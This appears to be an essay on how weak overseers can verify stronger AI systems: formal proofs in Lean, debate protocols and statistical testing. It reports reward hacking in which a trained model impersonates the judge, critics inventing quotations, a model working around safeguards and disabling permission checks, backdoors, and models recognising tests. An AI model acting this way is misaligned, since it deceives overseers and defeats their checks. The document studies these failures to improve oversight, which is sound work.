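One agent, guided by people, writes the specifications in Lean. Other agents search for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The proofs refer to a formal description of the instructions of AArch64, a processor type common in phones.

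They cover two parts of Signal's protocol: PQXDH, by which two people first agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. The agents proved four properties:

- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper can't learn the first key.
- Authentication: each person is really talking to the other.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.
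- Post-compromise security: after a theft of keys, the conversation can become secure again.

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. But the proofs cover only part of libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that they apply to a small program built for the purpose, which uses the library for one-to-one sessions and messages. A flaw in the rest of the library, or in the app that displays the messages, could still expose a conversation.

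The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description. (The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), reports only "over three million" lines of proof.) People don't need to check the 6.5 million lines, because a mistake there would make the kernel reject the proof. A mistake in the 26,000 lines could make the guarantee worthless without any proof failing. At 50 lines to a page, those lines would fill about 520 pages, which is more than most Signal users will read.

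### A proof that nobody can explain

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checkers accepted it, although nobody could explain why it worked.

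A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules to a proof of a famous conjecture as to a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. It needs enough time and memory to process the proof file, but no more mathematical insight for the conjecture than for the sum. A weak verifier can therefore learn from a much stronger prover that the conjecture is true, without learning why.

Five days after the first release, a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks. The first version was about 230 times as long and proved the same theorem, so the length of a formal proof is a poor guide to how hard the theorem is. The proofs about the OSS-Fuzz libraries are about ten times as long as the first Riemann proof, yet they establish only that some programs don't crash.

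According to Anthropic, Claude turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long. Claude's version contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. Part of its length comes from how Claude worked, since about 7% of the lines, not counting boilerplate, are left over from failed early attempts. Lean's kernel accepts unnecessary steps as long as each one is valid.

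### Proving that 2 + 2 = 5

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, given the definitions in the file. It does not check that the definitions mean what a reader expects. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, demonstrates this with six misleading Lean files, all of which build successfully:

| What the file does | What it appears to prove | What catches it |
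|---|---|---|
| adds the false claim as an axiom | 2 + 2 = 5 | listing the axioms |
| has a placeholder where the proof should be | 2 + 2 = 5 | a warning, and listing the axioms |
| switches off the kernel's check | 2 + 2 = 5 | running the stored proof through a checker again |
| uses a number system with only one number | 2 + 2 = 5 | reading the statement |
| redefines "+" so that it adds an extra 1 | 2 + 2 = 5 | reading the definition |
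| defines "prime" without requiring a number of at least 2 | 1 is prime | reading the definition |

Software can catch the first three tricks, but the other three pass every automatic check, including a second kernel written in another programming language, because the proofs are valid. For example, in a number system whose only member is 0, "2", "4" and "5" are all names for 0, so 2 + 2 equals 5.

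Honest provers make similar mistakes. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI published with AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed. Anthropic guarded against this in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by having a program compare its final statement with the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. This works for a famous theorem because mathematicians have already written and examined the statement, but new software has no such statement, so somebody has to write one.

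Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a way to reduce how much people must read. The company had AI models translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean and prove each translation faithful. People reviewed only the program that generates the specification for each translation, so the same review would cover a million translations. The models completed 97% of the statements on their own. They completed the rest after people spent about 15 hours solving six of the hardest.

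Theorem counts a translation as faithful only if a proof of either statement can be turned into a proof of the other and the parts of the two statements correspond. The first condition alone is not enough, because any two true statements meet it. A model could translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "true" and prove that the translation was faithful.

Errors can also occur in the software that a proof relies on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. This found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which the verified program runs. A second bug let an attacker make the program unusable. According to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the specification hadn't covered that kind of failure. The Ethereum Foundation publishes a list of such assumptions for one of its own Lean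 verifications, including the model of the processor, the tools that translate the code into Lean, and the theorem statements.

Testing helps check these assumptions. In the project with Theorem, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. To see whether the interpreter behaves like Python in practice, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on it and on the standard interpreter. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and that the remaining 850 or so involved known edge cases.

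A deceptive prover could also attack the kernel. The kernel is a program that takes proofs as input, and a system that finds bugs in other software might find one in the kernel that lets a false proof through. Kleppmann considers this virtually impossible because the checker is small and has been verified. Using several independently written kernels makes it harder still, since a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each. They would all accept it only if the rules of the logic were inconsistent or their developers had made the same mistake.

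### Proofs about the AI itself

All these theorems are about something an AI wrote. Proving a theorem about the AI itself is also possible in principle, because a neural network is a program whose weights and arithmetic can be expressed exactly in Lean or Rocq. The main difficulty is usually finding a statement worth proving.

Some statements are easy to write down, such as that a network steering a vehicle never outputs an angle above 30 degrees for inputs within certain ranges. Another is that a company produced a network's weights by running a particular training program on particular data. This second statement is about a computation, so a checker with enough computing power and a record of the random choices could confirm it by repeating the training. But that would show only where the network came from, and training carried out as the company claimed can still produce a network that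 behaves badly.

Nobody has a formal definition of properties such as honesty to give the prover, and with a poor definition, such as one that makes 1 a prime number, a valid proof can establish the wrong property. Suppose a company wants a proof that its AI agent never reveals a customer's password, and defines "reveal" as sending out the password's characters in order. A prover could then establish the property for an agent that sends passwords backwards, and the kernel would be right to accept the proof. Adding "or in reverse" to the definition would still not cover the other ways the agent could encode a password.

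A clearly defined property can also lack a certificate. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues defeat a verifier that has to find the evidence itself. Their theorem doesn't prevent a stronger system from giving that verifier a proof that a particular network is clean, if such a proof exists. But a stronger system can't give such a proof for the deep networks of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, because the honest networks also contain the hidden pairs of inputs.

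An overseer can often avoid these problems by asking for a certificate with each piece of work instead of a proof about the AI. This works for tasks like writing a program to an agreed specification or drawing up the two shifts, where the overseer can reject whatever fails the check, but not for deciding whom to hire, because nobody can say formally what would make the answer right. The certificate also covers only the work it comes with, so an agent could deliver a flawless proof about a messaging program and still have emailed the company's customer list to a stranger while writing it.

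## Can a weak judge verify claims by questioning stronger systems?

Suppose an AI tells the manager that the staff can't be split into three shifts in a way that keeps all the quarrelling colleagues apart. Even without a certificate, the manager's computer can check this claim by questioning the AI, as long as the questions depend on random numbers that the AI can't predict.

An *interactive proof* is a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier must finish in polynomial time but can toss coins. An honest prover convinces the verifier of any true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one, except with some small probability. The class of problems with such a protocol is called IP. The cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, so these protocols exist for exactly the problems a computer can solve with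 polynomial memory, however long it takes.

### Checking an enormous sum

The main tool behind Shamir's theorem is the *sum-check protocol*. For an example small enough to do by hand, take two shifts and three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, who have all quarrelled with each other. Let a, b and c be 0 for the early shift and 1 for the late one. The expression a + b − 2ab is 1 if Ann and Ben are on different shifts and 0 if they are on the same one. Multiplying the expressions for all three quarrels gives

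g(a, b, c) = (a + b − 2ab)(b + c − 2bc)(a + c − 2ac),

which is 1 for a valid split and 0 for any other. Adding up g over all eight splits therefore counts the valid ones. The true count is 0, but suppose a lying prover says it is 2.

The prover and verifier do all their arithmetic modulo the prime 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The verifier asks for the sum over b and c, leaving a as an unknown. The correct answer is p(a) = 2a − 2a². The prover can't send this, because the verifier will check that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, and p(0) + p(1) is 0. So the prover sends a false polynomial that passes this check, such as q(a) = 2 − a − a².

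The verifier now draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and substitutes it for a. The prover's polynomial gives −28, which is 73 modulo 101. The correct value is −40, or 61. The prover therefore has to defend another false claim, that g(5, b, c) adds up to 73.

The false claim survives this round only if p and q agree at the random number. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points modulo a prime (here 1 and 2), so the chance is at most 2/101, or about 2%. The verifier repeats the procedure for b and c, then computes g at the three random numbers itself. Over all three rounds, the false claim survives with probability at most 6/101, or about 6%.

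A larger prime makes this chance negligible. With three shifts and 1,000 people, each in at most ten quarrels, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible splits, so the verifier needs a prime larger than that, with at least 478 digits. It then does 1,000 rounds of fairly simple arithmetic. Its chance of accepting a false count is less than 20,000 in 3¹⁰⁰⁰.

The random numbers belong to the trusted base. If the prover in the example had known that the verifier would draw 2, its false polynomial would have worked.

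The protocol requires much more computation from the honest prover, which may have to add up an exponential number of terms. The protocol also works only for claims that can be written as a formula. The verifier finished by evaluating g at values such as a = 5, which was possible because g is a formula, even though there is no shift number 5. A person who can say whether a contract clause is fair could not say so for a clause that is "5 times included". Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult a black box, such as human judgement.

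### Two provers who expose each other

Adding a second prover avoids this problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, with each trained to win.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. She must also say how many lie below 512, so her count for at least one half of the range is wrong. Bob points out a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and checks whether that number is prime. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds.

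Any PSPACE question can be turned into a debate in which Alice and Bob take turns making statements, and the judge then decides the winner with a simple check. If the answer to the question is yes, Alice can win whatever Bob says, and if it is no, Bob can win whatever Alice says. There are far too many possible debates to examine, but if both sides play perfectly, the judge needs to see only one. The judge can consult a black box at the end of that debate, so the theorem still holds when the question depends on human judgement.

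This theorem assumes that the honest debater can play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge gets the final check right. An interactive proof is sound against every prover, but debate also needs one debater who is able and willing to expose the other. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting.

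### Making honesty affordable

Doubly-efficient debate, described in a 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, makes the honest debater's task feasible. Suppose a person could in principle check an AI's work in T steps, some of which need human judgement. One debater, Alice, writes out all T steps. The other, Bob, names one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

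The honest side must therefore be able to produce a complete argument that a person could follow, and to predict what people would say about each step. The judge must be right about the disputed step.

A second theorem allows for disagreement among people. In one example, an AI reviews research on caffeine and learning and says three-quarters of people would find a particular study flawed. If the other AI objects, human raters settle the dispute. The final answer must not be too sensitive to these proportions. If they all shift by at most δ, the probability of a given final answer must shift by at most Kδ.

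The number of judgements grows with K² instead of with the length of the work, but the published protocol still needs about 20 million samples to settle one dispute when K is 1. A more careful proof might show that far fewer are enough.

### Flaws that nobody can find

An AI may reach a conclusion through reasoning that would be too long to write out in human-readable form. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters then have to break the claim into parts, break those into smaller parts, and explore only a limited path. As a result, a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found this problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges.

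*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two different secret primes, each 300 digits long. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but there is no known fast method for finding its factors on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. If he challenges a true one, Alice can defend it and win.

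In this case the judge could run the fast test too, but most questions have no such test. The judge also cannot side with Bob whenever he insists there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

In *Prover-estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He gives a probability for each of Alice's subclaims, and she picks one estimate to challenge as too high or too low. In the example, Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely to be that range. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, while the conclusion that all ten are true has no chance. Alice can't locate the factor either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, he is off by about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size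 of Bob's error, so she gains little.

The theorem requires that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument and that the argument is *stable*. This means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of changing, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, where ρ is a modest number. For example, if 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument fails when any one of its ten subclaims fails, ρ is 10.

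A true claim loses if every argument for it is unstable, so the protocol gives up completeness to stay sound. The current version of the paper (July 2026) corrects an error in the original definition of stability that affected the main theorem.

An honest Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. The theorem shows that he can compute them with a limited multiple of Alice's computing power. But with q subclaims at each level, this multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

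The judge has to be right about the last subclaim, which is small enough to judge directly. Even then, successful training guarantees only that Alice is right on average, answering all but a small share of questions correctly, and that share could include a rare but dangerous question. The reward for honesty may also be small. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average score of only 1/4,096, although the last round alone can be worth up to 1.

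### Experiments with weaker judges

Experiments so far have mostly used short debates in ordinary language, which lack the structure the theorems require. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, with or without a critic that could agree or object. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The last column of the table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones equally.

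| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

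The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain these results, since debate helped when the gap was 8.5 points but not when it was 13.2. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them, but five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

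A judge's errors matter more when its verdicts train the stronger model, because the model can learn to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Without a critic, the trained model peaked at 72.6% accuracy and then got worse as it learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers contained text impersonating another participant, such as the judge. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers, which would not be available where a weak judge is needed, gave 77.3%.

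The critic learned to fool the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. Against an even weaker judge, the critic made up quotations. When the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, which is some evidence against the hope that lies are easy to refute.

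In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Individual judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Guessing would give 50%, so debate may have helped partly by making people less confident in wrong answers. Hearing one AI argue for one answer didn't help. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

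Among the AI judges in the same study, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. This method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did about 3% worse than debate with stronger judges.

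All these gaps in ability are probably small compared with the gap between people and a much more capable AI. Elasky and colleagues cite 2025 work by Joshua Engels and colleagues on four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Must the judge know what the system knows?

Debate can fail if the system knows something relevant that no argument can convey to the judge. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a demanding standard to rule this out. *Towards formalizing universality* calls a question-answering system, used as an overseer, *ascription universal* if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Roughly, the overseer must know at least as much as the computation does under any reasonable account of what the computation believes. Whether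 debate keeps working for ever more capable systems seems to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

To verify a coarse property, the overseer needs to know only what the system knows that bears on that property. This can be very little. The bank's verifier, for example, can prove that the total never changes without knowing anything the agent knows. For other coarse properties, the overseer would need to know nearly everything the system knows. Almost anything the agent knows about markets, customers or its own later moves could affect whether a plan will bankrupt the bank.

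Verification is also easier when a few mistaken judgements wouldn't change the answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation *robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the human judgements it uses never changes the result. If the prover can't break standard cryptography, a single prover can then convince a verifier that consults only about 1/ε judgements. If ε is 1%, the verifier needs on the order of 100 judgements, whether the computation uses ten thousand or ten million.

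Errors like this needn't change the verdict on whether most of a contract's 10,000 clauses are fair, if the true share is well above half, but they can change the verdict on whether no clause is unfair, because a single unfair clause makes that claim false. Safety properties are usually like the second claim, since a single violation is enough to break them.

### When the judge's mistakes point the same way

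*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. People make mistakes, but a majority vote can easily correct random ones. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of judging a step correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a misleading feature of the step lowers everyone's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more people lowers that figure further.

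Using more AI judges has a similar problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how much copies of the same model share mistakes, on a scale from 0 (their errors are unrelated) to 1 (they always err together). Juries of Qwen3 models scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on one benchmark. Juries that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

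A skilled debater has an incentive to look for such mistakes. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge rules on a single step. If people reliably misjudge some kind of step, a dishonest Alice can put her error in a step of that kind, and a dishonest Bob can challenge a correct step of that kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some subset of questions. A robust computation can withstand these errors only if they affect no more than the tolerated share of its judgements.

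Debate may never reduce a question about an AI's intentions to a step that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues observe that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody reveals the coin. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether an agent will betray its overseers once it has the chance. They can break the question into smaller ones about the agent's past actions, but an honest agent and a patient dishonest one may have identical records. The judge then has to rely on an impression of the agent, which a dishonest agent could have spent years shaping.

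## What can testing alone guarantee?

A verifier with no proof to check and no debate it can trust can still run a system many times and count the failures. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, the count gives a statistical guarantee about how often the system fails.

### A run of tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the requests it receives in use. The verifier draws n requests independently from the same source and tries them. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability

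(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If a system fails each test with a probability p of 3/n or more, its chance of passing n independent tests is at most e⁻³, or about 5%. A verifier that sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. The 95% describes the method, which would wrongly accept a system with a higher failure rate at most 5% of the time. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence.

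The formula does not depend on the system's size or how it works, so a network with a trillion weights needs no more tests than a pocket calculator. This makes the method well suited to a weak verifier.

The verifier has to recognise failures. If it overlooks half of them at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it never notices a certain kind of failure, such as a subtle lie, no number of tests can bound how often that kind occurs.

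### Bounds for other situations

Most systems fail some of their tests. *Hoeffding's inequality* covers this case. If p̂ is the share of tests that failed, then for any margin ε

P(p ≥ p̂ + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²),

provided that the tests are independent draws from real use. With 15,000 tests, the true failure rate is less than one percentage point above the observed rate, with 95% confidence.

*Statistical model checking* applies the same idea to whole runs of a simulated system. The verifier simulates N runs and counts how many have some property, such as a robot's battery lasting all day. The observed share p̂ then satisfies

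P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ δ if N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²),

provided that the runs are independent and the simulator produces them with the right probabilities. About 18,400 runs give an error below one percentage point with 95% confidence, whether the simulator has ten states or more states than anyone could list. Each run has to end, so the method can check a deadline but not a promise that something will happen eventually.

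Engineers often use data to choose a design, and the same data can't then serve as an untouched test of it. The *scenario approach*, which the control theorists Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed, allows for this. Suppose engineers choose the cheapest cooling system that would have kept a cold store within its limits on each of N recorded days. If the design has d adjustable numbers, the probability that it fails on more than a share ε of future days is at most

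Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i days out of N. This holds if the days are independent draws from the same source and the choice of design is a convex optimisation problem. With one adjustable number, the sum is just (1 − ε)^N, the formula for tests without a failure, so 1,000 days give a bound of 0.3%. With ten adjustable numbers the bound is about 1.6%.

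*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee about the next case. The verifier scores how wrong a model was on n past cases and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If s_k is the k-th lowest, then

P(next score ≤ s_k) ≥ k/(n + 1),

provided that the past and next cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. For example, after 99 forecasts the chance that the next error is larger than all the previous ones is at most 1%. This is an average over all kinds of case. A weather model could meet it while being wrong about nearly every hurricane.

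### Why testing can't show ultra-high reliability

Aviation rules commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this isn't unreasonable, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

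In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing for such a rate would take (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). A system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion runs for about 10¹⁰ hours, on average, before it fails. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

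Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the time needed enough. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six rounds of debugging. If the rate kept falling at the same pace, the program would reach the target once its 23rd bug was fixed, but finding that bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, should expect another t hours without one with probability

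t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. For an even chance of a billion good hours, the observer must first have seen a billion. An observer with good reasons for trusting the system needs less testing, but then the confidence comes mostly from those reasons. In one of their examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million good hours essentially has to believe before testing that the system will achieve them.

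Some systems can be tested in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) also argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

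### A billion requests a day

An AI model that answers separate requests is easier to test than an aircraft, because thousands of copies can answer test requests at the same time. But it also has far more opportunities to fail. The table shows what tests without a failure would guarantee, with 95% confidence, for an AI that answers a billion requests a day:

| Tests without a failure | Bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows |
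|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 a day |
| 11 trillion | 1 in 3.7 trillion | 1 every ten years |

Three billion tests equal three days of traffic, so a large developer could run them, but eleven trillion equal 30 years. Checking three billion answers at a minute each would take people about 25,000 working years. The developer would need another AI to check them, and any failures that AI missed would loosen the bound.

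Even a very low rate can produce many cases at this scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring inside the company detected the model working around safeguards, or launching other agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks, not pursuing a goal of its own. At a billion requests a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 cases daily.

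### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A developer may be able to estimate a failure rate too low to observe by extrapolating from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may produce a refusal the first time and dangerous instructions the thousandth. They call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour the request's *elicitation probability*.

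Their method measures this probability for a few hundred or a thousand test requests and fits a curve to the ten highest values. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that −ln Q(n) often shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If it is 8 for n = 100 and 4 for n = 1,000, the forecast is 2 for n = 10,000 and 1 for n = 100,000. So the worst request in 1,000 produces the behaviour about 2% of the time (e⁻⁴), and the worst in 100,000 should produce it about 37% of the time (e⁻¹).

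Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. When they forecast how effective the worst request would be at eliciting instructions for chemical and biological weapons and similar dangerous substances, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error on a logarithmic scale was still a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the risk.

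The method gives an estimate without a bound. It assumes that test requests come from the same source as real ones, that attackers don't adapt to the model, and that rare failures are the far end of a smooth range. A backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger wouldn't affect the ten highest probabilities, so the forecast would miss it.

Measuring elicitation probabilities by plain repetition takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) uses *importance sampling* to reduce the number needed. The method alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the alteration made a harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method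 can estimate a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas plain sampling would find no failures in 500 samples about 95% of the time.

The method needs the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent changes of wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully, but a 19% chance for a paraphrase of it. A test set with only one wording of each question can therefore miss most of the risk.

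Other researchers have tried different ways to reach rare outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches a model's internal activations.

### When the tests aren't a fair sample

The simplest way for a bound to fail is for people to start using the system differently. If no kind of request is more than k times as common in real use as in the tests, the failure rate is at most k times as high, and the bound becomes 3k/n. But if a new feature attracts kinds of requests that the tests never included, no value of k is large enough.

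A low average failure rate doesn't protect a system from an attacker, who can pick the requests that fail. If one request in a billion makes an AI reveal its users' passwords, an attacker who finds that request can send it every day. Attackers can also exploit randomness. If a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

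Developers can spoil a test set by using it to improve the system. In the extreme case, a program that stores the right answers to all n tests will pass them and may fail everything else. If a developer instead prepares k versions before seeing the tests and keeps one that passes them all, the bound rises only from ln(20)/n (the 3/n above) to ln(20k)/n, which is about 10/n for 1,000 versions.

Training on the tests weakens the guarantee much more, because training can choose among all possible settings of the weights. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 settings, so the same formula gives a bound of about 11 billion divided by n. The bound now depends on the size of the system again, and with fewer than 11 billion tests it exceeds 1, so this argument guarantees nothing.

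Testing again after every change avoids the problem. Even a bug fix requires new tests because, as Littlewood and Strigini warn, it can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault may be than the original.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system that can distinguish tests from real use might behave well only in tests. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and mistakes a share f of real requests for tests. Suppose also that it never fails when it takes a request for a test, and otherwise fails at some rate q. It then fails at the rate (1 − r)q in tests and (1 − f)q in real use. If n tests produce no failure, the verifier can conclude only that the failure rate in real use is below

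(1 − f)/(1 − r) × 3/n.

If the system can't tell when it is being tested, r equals f and the bound is 3/n as before, but if it recognises every test, r is 1 and there is no bound.

Current models can come close to that. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from several traditional kinds of test as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. At 98.9%, the formula loosens the bound by a factor of 86. A bound of one in a million would then take about 260 million tests instead of three million, and at 100% no number of tests would be enough.

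*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on a more varied collection of 746 transcripts. It measured how often a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

These figures show what models can do when asked directly, but a model may not think about the question on its own, or may not act on the answer. Anthropic has measured something closer to the r in the formula. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used interpretability tools to look for conversations in which awareness of a test shaped a choice the model made. Anthropic found this in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1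 and 32% for Opus 5.

If r is 43% and f is zero, the bound loosens by a factor of only 1.75. But this assumes that the model recognises dangerous and harmless scenarios as tests equally often, and extreme scenarios are probably easier to recognise. Anthropic said it withheld full results on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often written that they were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

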